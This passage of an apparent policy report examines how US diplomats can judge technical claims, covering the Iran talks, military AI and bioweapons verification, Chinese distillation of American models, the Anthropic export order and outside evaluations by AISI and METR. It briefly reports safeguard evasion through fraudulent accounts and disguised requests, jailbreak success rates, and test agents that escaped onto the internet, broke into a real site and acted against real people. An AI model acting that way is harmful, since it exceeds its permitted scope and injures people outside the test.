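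### The administration's answer and the decision for war

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly defended Witkoff and Kushner as "experienced dealmakers" in a statement that Wang (2026) quotes in the Time article *'It's Not Working'*. Kelly credited them with ending the war between Israel and Hamas and bringing home Americans detained abroad, and said the former diplomats criticizing them had done nothing to curb Iran. Another official said Vice President Vance and Secretary Rubio were working with the two envoys on the talks.

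This defense has some merit. Good negotiators don't have to be career diplomats, as even one of the critics in Wang's article conceded, and Kushner's method of looking for shared interests can work without a physics degree. But neither White House statement addressed what Witkoff had said about the fuel, and a ceasefire in Gaza is not evidence that he was right. Robert Einhorn, who took part in earlier Iran talks for the State Department, told Wang that experts are needed to define a demand like "zero enrichment", which might or might not cover the supporting infrastructure and the uranium that Iran had already enriched.

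Edward Wong, a New York Times correspondent, said on WBUR's *Inside the breakdown of U.S.-Iran nuclear talks* (2026) that no nuclear expert accompanied the envoys. In 2015, the national laboratories had worked through weekends for the negotiators. Correcting the 2026 claim about the fuel would have required only one IAEA report and simple arithmetic.

A better-informed envoy might not have prevented the war. Davenport thinks Trump had probably already decided to attack by the end of the third round, and that only complete Iranian capitulation would have stopped him. Wong also thought Washington might already have been moving towards war while Witkoff and Kushner believed they were negotiating. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who had worked to bridge gaps in the 2015 talks, doubted that Witkoff was deceiving the Iranians. Vaez thought the administration wanted a yes or no answer,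 not weeks of technical talks.

Yet Davenport also argues that the envoys' reports fed Trump's impatience and probably shaped his view that Iran was not serious. Those reports can have mattered less the more firmly Trump had already decided. The recordings can't settle how much they mattered, because Witkoff was speaking after the attack had begun and had reason to justify it. The recordings are good evidence of what he did not understand about the reactor, but weaker evidence of what he had told the president beforehand.

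### A trained official and an untrained one

Yeaw was far better qualified than Witkoff, but Yeaw's claim was harder to check. IAEA inspectors in Iran had counted the fuel and the agency had reported the totals, so even a diplomat without scientific training could show that Witkoff was wrong. A NORSAR seismologist could not say whether Yeaw's claim was true, because inspectors had no right to visit Lop Nur, the international network was not sensitive enough to identify such a small event, and Washington kept any further evidence secret.

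Training still has value here. An official with a clearance and Yeaw's background can question the analysts who hold the secret data, which an outsider cannot do. But other governments cannot tell from his qualifications whether he asked the right questions, and his remark about the seismic graphs is a reason for some doubt. A second reader from a national laboratory, with the power to change the text, would have been a useful safeguard.

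The Iran talks needed much less new expertise. The government already employed people who could explain the difference between reactor fuel and enrichment gas, but the White House sent two envoys without them. This fits former officials' complaint that special envoys bypass the department's specialists. Hiring more scientists at State would not have helped unless one of them had been in Geneva or had briefed Witkoff before he spoke to the president.

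## AI claims that American diplomats already carry

Witkoff's mistake about the reactor fuel was easy to check because the IAEA had counted the fuel. No international inspectorate examines AI models or their training data, but American diplomats still make claims about AI to other governments at biological weapons meetings, in military diplomacy and in disputes with China and Europe. Most of these claims started with the White House, another agency or a company.

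### The declaration on military AI

The legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the department's most substantial work of its own on AI. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* names the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, a predecessor of ACN, as its author. American forces would have to keep most of the declaration's promises, and the Defense Department updated its own directive on autonomous weapons at about the same time, in early 2023.

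The department introduced the declaration at a summit hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. According to ExecutiveGov, it calls for rigorous testing, monitoring and auditing of military AI, assessment by senior officials, and a way to deactivate systems. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists commitments to reduce bias, define what a system is for and train the people who use it.

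A diplomat who asks another government to promise "rigorous testing" should expect to be asked how much testing is enough. A standard statistical rule is a starting point. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

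- After 300 trials without a failure, the system could still fail up to 1 percent of the time.
- Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule works only if the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a weapon designed for a war that hasn't happened. A diplomat doesn't need to run the trials, but should ask how many there were and how closely they resembled combat.

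The department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a follow-up meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration's ten measures, and they planned three working groups. Countries sent fewer than three participants on average, so many delegations probably did not include both a diplomat and someone who tests military software.

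Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the effort but called it "information sharing not policymaking" in The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. He pointed out that the countries whose military AI was most worrying were absent. China, Russia, India and Israel had not signed.

The declaration's status in 2026 is uncertain. It isn't a treaty and has no expiry date, so governments can stop working on it without announcing anything. When DiNanno described the work of ACN and the Bureau of Emerging Threats to the Senate in March, he didn't mention the declaration. He talked about making American AI security the "international gold standard". To support this larger claim, someone would have to compare American systems with everyone else's.

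### An AI system to police the ban on biological weapons

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has no formal verification system, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. The White House published no accompanying plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by someone who has followed the treaty's meetings for 29 years, mentions a rumour that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. pressed for the passage late in the drafting.

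The department therefore had to work out what the president had promised. In October the United States (2025) used looser wording, inviting other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", which commits the government to much less than promising a verification system would.

DiNanno presented the idea in Geneva on 15 December at a lunchtime event, alongside officials from the Departments of War, Health and Energy. The first question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno's suggestions included:

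- helping governments fill in the yearly reports that they exchange voluntarily under the convention;
- flagging research that might be a problem;
- monitoring supply chains and detecting an attack early;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA.

According to The Trench, he said halfway through his speech that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. A scientific adviser from the Energy Department raised technical difficulties, including how to keep such tools reliable as newer ones replace them. But the speakers sidestepped audience questions about how to show that the system worked. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, also found many aspects unresolved, though it took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level interest.

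Outside specialists have been more specific about what a system could detect. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests comparing governments' reports with public budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. Software could flag a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases, or a drop in publications from a laboratory that used to publish often. A human analyst would then decide whether to ask the government concerned about the change. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, examined related uses in laboratory monitoring and export controls (SIPRI, 2026).

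None of this would detect a biological weapon directly. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that the equipment and methods for making a medicine can also make a weapon, and an observer can't immediately tell which one is being made. Some specialists have concluded that true verification may be impossible.

Weapons programmes are also rare, so even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a system watches 10,000 laboratories, five of which hide weapons work. If it catches 80 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent, it will flag four guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones.

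- Correct flags: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- False flags: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100

Only about one flag in 26 would point to a weapons programme. Catching all five programmes would hardly improve that ratio, because there would still be about 100 false alarms. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent of innocent laboratories would help far more, leaving 4 correct flags and about 10 false alarms. A diplomat who had done this calculation would ask the system's designers about false alarms before asking how many weapons programmes it could find.

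Someone would then have to investigate the flags, but the convention provides for no routine inspections. The data are also incomplete. According to the Georgetown article, 113 countries submitted yearly reports but 74 kept theirs restricted, so software trained on public reports would have data from only 39. It would also flag open countries more often than secretive ones.

The experts see some merit in the idea. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, support AI as an aid to analysts but not as a substitute for human judgement on compliance. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, sees both an opportunity and a responsibility to use it in a way that builds confidence. Fluegel thinks the technical objections are sound but partly miss the point, because a president has taken an interest in a neglected treaty and even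 Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Diplomats could use that interest to get poorer countries help with their reports. This is a good political argument, but it doesn't make DiNanno's promise of a working system "in the very near term" easier to keep.

The Biological Weapons Convention's working group opened its ninth session on 17 August 2026. By then, the only working paper for the session was an Iranian one about attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That day, the American delegation raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The group's last scheduled session begins on 7 December.

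In a funding notice updated in June, the State Department (2026) sought outside help with a related problem, inviting universities, nonprofits and companies to propose ways to evaluate chemical and biological AI models and guard against their misuse. The notice concerns the danger that AI might help someone make a weapon, not the use of AI to detect a government making one. Seeking outside expertise is sensible, but officials still need to know enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

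### The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but American officials object to Chinese companies doing it secretly with American models.

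Much of the early public evidence came from the American companies. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The companies were in a position to know because they hold the account records, but they also had a commercial reason to want the government to act against cheaper competitors.

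The White House adopted the accusation in April, and the State Department sent it worldwide a day later. *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report carried by GMA News, describes a cable telling diplomats to warn other governments about using distilled models. The department sent a separate message for delivery in Beijing.

Besides alleging copying, the department told diplomats in its cable that distilled models seem to match the originals "on select benchmarks" but fall short of their full performance. That claim can be tested, and a diplomat would need to know which benchmarks were used and who ran the comparison. The department also alleged that the copying campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Distillation produces a new model and removes nothing from the old one, so "strip" describes it poorly. The new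 model may lack safeguards because its developer removed refusals from the training data or because the developer never added any safeguards. Only removing the refusals would be deliberate stripping, and proving it would require evidence from inside the Chinese company.

The cable's last charge was that the campaigns undo mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth seeking". No generally accepted test measures either quality, so a diplomat would be wise to leave that charge out. Reuters does not report any testing by the department to support the cable's claims.

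On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: the three that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests. This made the basic accusation much easier to defend than it had been in April. China rejected the accusation the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

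The agencies also made claims that account records cannot prove. CyberScoop quotes them as writing that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, which does not mean the government ordered it.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms secretly collected American models' answers | Account, payment and network records | The American companies |
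| They trained their own models on the answers | Training data, or distinctive habits that the models share | Mainly the Chinese firms |
| This explains most of their progress | Similar models trained with and without the answers | The Chinese firms, if anyone |
| Beijing knew | Intercepted messages or informants | Intelligence agencies |

How much distillation explains is still in dispute. The agencies' word "core" suggests that it mattered most. An article in Just Security concluded more cautiously that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", so real engineering may also have contributed. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues the distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice. If he is right,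 the Chinese companies should fall behind once they lose access, which would be better evidence of distillation's role than anything available now.

Anthropic's figures alone can't show how much the copying contributed to China's progress. AI developers measure text in tokens, or short pieces of words. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion tokens a large model may learn from in its first stage of training. But developers would use the answers mostly in later stages, where a small number of good examples can greatly change what a model does. It would therefore be wrong for an American diplomat to cite the 16 million as proof that China's progress was stolen, or for a Chinese official to cite the 0.2 percent as proof that the copying hardly mattered.

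Diplomats also need to use the word "steal" carefully, because distillation is an ordinary way to make a cheaper model. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis arguing that the dispute had let Washington extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy. A Chinese university has its own reasons to argue this, but governments that want cheap AI models may find the argument persuasive. A diplomat could best answer it by sticking to the fake accounts and disguised requests, for which the evidence is strongest.

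### Rubio's "kill switch" cable

In July the department had to defend an American decision in which it had no visible part. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, a more powerful model that few customers could use. Three days later the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department gave the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) identifies the sender as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related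 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The two sides explained the order differently. Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concern and called the affair a "misunderstanding" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed the order on the company's response to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

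A foreign official could fairly have asked why nationality mattered, since a trick that defeats a model's safeguards works just as well for an American. The reason may have been more legal than technical, because export controls give Commerce power over foreigners' access. An American diplomat would have needed Commerce to explain the reason and to give some idea of what the officials had made the models do.

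Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. In a 16 July cable to American diplomats, Rubio replied that "pausing narrow uses or requiring a 30-day testing window" was not a kill switch and that the government had no "magic button".

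A careful reader in the department could have found two problems in the first of those phrases without any technical training. The cable called the June ban a pause in "narrow uses", though the order covered every foreigner in the world. It also described the testing window as a requirement, though President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their models voluntarily.

The "magic button" line is accurate if it means officials themselves had no device for turning off the models. But customers use models like Fable through the company's computers, so the company can cut off their access at any time, and the government can order it to. A customer who has downloaded a model and runs it on local machines doesn't face that risk. Rubio's cable also promised that American companies could build AI infrastructure with little "backdoor risk". A backdoor is a hidden way into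 a system, and a system without one can still depend on a supplier in another country.

The cable mentioned neither Anthropic nor the ban. When Reuters asked about it, the White House referred the question to the State Department, which pointed to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, against countries' efforts to build their own AI. That may be good trade policy, but it doesn't answer Grudler. American diplomats could have said more frankly that the government had restricted two models for 18 days on security grounds, had lifted the restrictions, and could do the same again. This would have been harder to say in Brussels, but their hosts could not have disproved it.

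### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN that the government would stop saying "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary in the bureau that handles international organizations, emailed staff telling them to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in all documents and positions, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). American representatives used the new term at a Security Council meeting on AI the next day.

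In October the department extended the change to all its official communications, including emails, speeches, websites and job titles. Legal language and historical records are exempt, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

The change makes the language somewhat less precise because the phrase already had a meaning. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, and some governments, companies and lawmakers want special rules for such systems. If an American diplomat now says that no country should release super intelligence without testing it, a listener can't tell whether the proposal covers such a future system or existing translation software, and a literal translation will be just as unclear.

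The exemption for legal language limits the damage, since an agreement can still say "artificial intelligence" and define it. Diplomats can also name the particular model or ability they mean, which was good practice before the order. But the department's speeches and legal texts will now use different words for the same thing. In a field where "violation" and "concern" have separate official meanings, staff should at least be allowed to add a definition.

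### Who goes to the talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Chhabra is a lawyer, and Center is a historian. Yang Tao, a diplomat, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries.

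A lawyer and a historian can lead such a meeting well, just as John Kerry led the Iran talks without being a physicist. But the job titles don't show whether either delegation included the equivalent of James Timbie, or anyone who had recently tested a large model. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could make that promise without much technical advice, but checking that they keep it would mean examining some of the most secret computer systems in either country. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

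The subject has since become more technical. ABC News reported that officials expected AI to be a key topic of Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after the advisory on distillation. If the Chinese side defends distillation as a standard technique, an American negotiator has to know that this is true to bring the conversation back to the fake accounts. That negotiator can no longer come from Center's old post, which Rubio's reorganization eliminated.

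## Who could check a frontier AI risk claim for a diplomat

A negotiator who can't judge a claim about an AI model can ask someone else to check it, but almost everyone with good evidence about the newest models got it from the companies that built them. The main exception is models that anyone can download. A government laboratory or a university can test those without permission, so a diplomat can get an answer that depends on neither the developer nor a defense agency. For a claim about a company's unreleased models, or about how fast the company is improving them, the diplomat has to rely on the company, on someone the company gave access to or, if the company is foreign, on spies.

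Two reports from late 2026 show how far an outsider can check such evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government testing body, describes how two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published about four weeks earlier by METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An official without technical training can put sensible limits on the British claim by reading the test conditions. Nobody outside can fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind it.

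### Who can see what

AI companies know the most because they hold their models' training data, their customers' account records and test results for unreleased models. OpenAI, for instance, credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend) partly to changes in the training data and in how the company graded the model during training. An outside tester can measure how the finished model behaves but has to rely on OpenAI's explanation of the cause.

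AI companies have mixed motives for warning that a model is dangerous, because the warning may bring restrictions but also advertises how capable the model is. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability "Critical" under its own safety rules when it launched the model in November. AISI later said that its results supported the rating (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A diplomat who had dismissed the rating as marketing would have been wrong.

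International scientific panels are the most independent of the companies but have the least direct access to the evidence. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and a separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report. Both review research that others have published. Other governments would find it harder to dismiss their conclusions as American or Chinese, but the conclusions arrive too late for a diplomat who has to answer a new claim within a week. American diplomats would also find it awkward to cite the UN panel, because the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing its members.

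| Source | What it can see | Who grants access | Can the State Department call on it? | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own models, released or not, and customers' records | The companies themselves | It can ask but not compel | Whether a disinterested expert would agree |
| Defense and intelligence agencies | Secret intelligence on foreign developers; classified tests | Nobody, for spying abroad; usually the company, for unreleased American models | Yes, through INR and interagency meetings | Claims that a foreign government wants to check for itself |
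| National laboratories | Whether a model's answers would really help someone build a weapon | The Energy Department, plus the company for unreleased models | Yes, if the Energy Department agrees | Questions outside their specialties, such as a company's pace of research |
| CAISI | Models that companies submit, and any it can download | The companies, except for downloadable models | It can ask, but has no listed seat | Claims about models that companies keep back |
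| AISI | Much the same as CAISI | Much the same as CAISI | It can read the public reports and ask the British government | How a model would do against a real, defended company |
| METR | Companies' internal data, when they agree | The companies | It can read the public reports and ask | Disputes over evidence that a company has redacted |
| International panels | Published research | Nobody | It can read the public reports | New claims, and claims that rest on secret data |

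The department can reach every source in the table in some way, but it can't order any of them to test a particular claim by a particular date.

### Whether State has a seat in American testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the most obvious place for an American diplomat to ask. It tests unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing.

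On the public record, the State Department has no formal role in testing AI for national security risks. When Commerce set up an interagency task force for this testing in November 2024, the first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the NSA and ten national laboratories. Lutnick's 2025 statement listed Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as CAISI's partners on evaluations, but not State. Commerce expected the task force to grow, so State may have joined later, and its officials may attend meetings informally.

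The omission is odd because Lutnick also gave CAISI the diplomatic job of representing American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. State had earlier shared in the diplomatic work when it and Commerce hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024.

A seat would let State's officials identify the claims they will have to defend abroad and ask for tests before a cable goes out. The April cable on distillation, for example, included the claim that the copied Chinese models fell short of the originals' full performance. CAISI could test part of that claim without anyone's permission, because several Chinese developers let people download their models. It made a similar comparison in September 2025 and found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on most tests. Such a comparison doesn't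 show why a model lags, or whether its developer copied anything.

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has interests of its own. It promotes American industry, and in June it ordered the ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models. If a European official asked whether the danger had justified the ban, a CAISI test would be evidence from the same department that ordered it. An American diplomat would do better to have a second source as well.

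### What the British test found

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. AISI built an earlier one, called The Last Ones, that requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. Constantin reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the testers planted no weak path for a model to find.

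| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and headline writers used those figures. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. An official who quotes the figures from the best run should say that they come from the best run.

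### Reading the conditions

A non-specialist can use three conditions of the institute's tests to limit the claim. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains them in plain language: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The safeguards are the part of a model or its surrounding software that refuses dangerous requests. The test was run with them off, so it measured what the model can do, not necessarily what an ordinary customer can get it to do. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), makes this point in its abstract. But safeguards don't stop every dangerous request. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests,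 so about one in 12 got through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

Safeguards also offer no protection if someone steals the model, or if another developer releases a downloadable model of equal ability. AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability, and it later measured a narrower gap. The institute warned that these measurements don't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability. Still, a diplomat negotiating rules that will last five years should give the safeguards much less weight than a diplomat answering a question about the product on sale today.

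Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the earlier range but no defenders to notice and stop the attack, so the official can't say the model would have beaten a company whose staff were watching for intruders. The median time matters because a team has more chance of catching an intruder who needs 15 hours than one who needs five. A specialist would have to judge how much more, since it depends on how visible the model's activity was and how well the team worked.

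The setup error made the test easier, but an official can't tell how much easier from the words "head start". The official could ask the institute whether the models used the extra access, whether they could have succeeded without it, and whether the institute has repeated the test with the error fixed. Anyone can ask those questions, but judging the answer to the second takes someone who understands how the network was laid out.

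An official could defend a talking point that includes the test conditions: "In a British government test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated network in all 12 attempts. Its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the testers had accidentally given the model some extra access." "An American AI model can break into any company for $50" is a bad talking point because it omits those conditions.

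The conditions weaken the comparison between models less. The institute also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, and that model failed every time. If it had the same extra access, the setup error can't explain the difference either. A foreign official who cited the conditions to argue that nothing important had changed would be misreading them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are good evidence that it succeeds on this network at least three times in four, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of matching them. But the institute ran all 12 tests against the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. For GPT-6 Astra, the result covers only "runs that finished", so a diplomat should also ask about the runs that didn't.

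A second test supports the same conclusion. The security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular used different problems, so a flaw in the British network can't explain its result. But it worked with OpenAI on the tests, so its evidence is not fully independent.

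### What Anthropic's redactions hide

METR's assessment is harder for an outsider to use, although its staff saw much more of the company than most evaluators do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

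The evidence that METR could discuss openly comes mostly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from other developers. An official who repeats "twice as fast" should also give the range and say that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

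METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase in a doubled pace, and without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. This estimate is rough because METR calls the 80 percent substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and argue about the statistics, but they can't test the unreleased ones, which matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models' scores make that reading hard to sustain.

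Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main subjects:

- intermediate measures of progress;
- estimates of how much better methods, as opposed to more computing power, had improved the models;
- details of possible bottlenecks;
- forecasts for future models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. A foreign official might fairly ask which obstacles METR considered, and whether a shortage of chips or good experiments could slow progress. Most of the analysis that would answer those questions is redacted, so an American diplomat could reply only that METR had looked for obstacles.

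Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Governments worried about an AI race should have some sympathy with that reason. The redactions also protect the company's trade secrets, and a reader can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which purpose. Even publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

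METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway. A diplomat therefore can't cite the assessment for or against a claim that the company devotes enough computing power to safety.

A second evaluator could examine the hidden evidence under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. That would keep Anthropic's secrets and still give outsiders a second opinion, much as the national laboratories checked each other's calculations during the Iran talks. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company. Either step would help a diplomat, but the State Department couldn't issue the subpoena itself.

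### Access and judgement

People often call an evaluator "independent" without saying whether they mean its access to evidence or its judgement. An evaluator has independent access if it can get the evidence without permission from the people it is evaluating, and independent judgement if it can reach and publish a conclusion they dislike. METR has a good deal of independent judgement but very little independent access.

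METR's record on judgement is good. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the company's use of a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a warning threshold the company had set for itself. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. Its findings are somewhat more convincing because the team changed its mind during the investigation.

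METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Few people can do this kind of evaluation, and AI companies want to hire them. A diplomat looking for an expert with no ties to the industry may find only people who know too little about it.

The terms of METR's access have varied a lot within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the November assessment, METR saw much more but could publish less of what it saw.

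Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement with METR in October. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes access close to that of the company's staff. A Japanese-language report (Akinai, 2026) adds that six METR people received company computers, office space, and tools nearly equal to those of Anthropic's risk team. It also says that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. This improves what METR can see and say. But Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

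Access can also shrink because a test goes wrong. On 29 July, models that Irregular was testing for OpenAI reached the public internet through a configuration mistake and broke into a real site. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testers, including their requests for internet access, according to CyberScoop. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, so a diplomat who needed a new test in September would have had to wait.

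| Evaluator and subject | Needs the subject's permission? | Can publish an unwelcome conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| NORSAR, on a suspected Chinese nuclear test | No | Yes |
| CAISI, on a downloadable Chinese model | No | Yes, if Commerce allows it |
| American intelligence agencies, on a Chinese developer's secrets | No | Only what the government declassifies |
| METR, on Anthropic's unreleased models | Yes | Yes, but without much of the evidence |

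### Why nuclear tests are easier to check from outside

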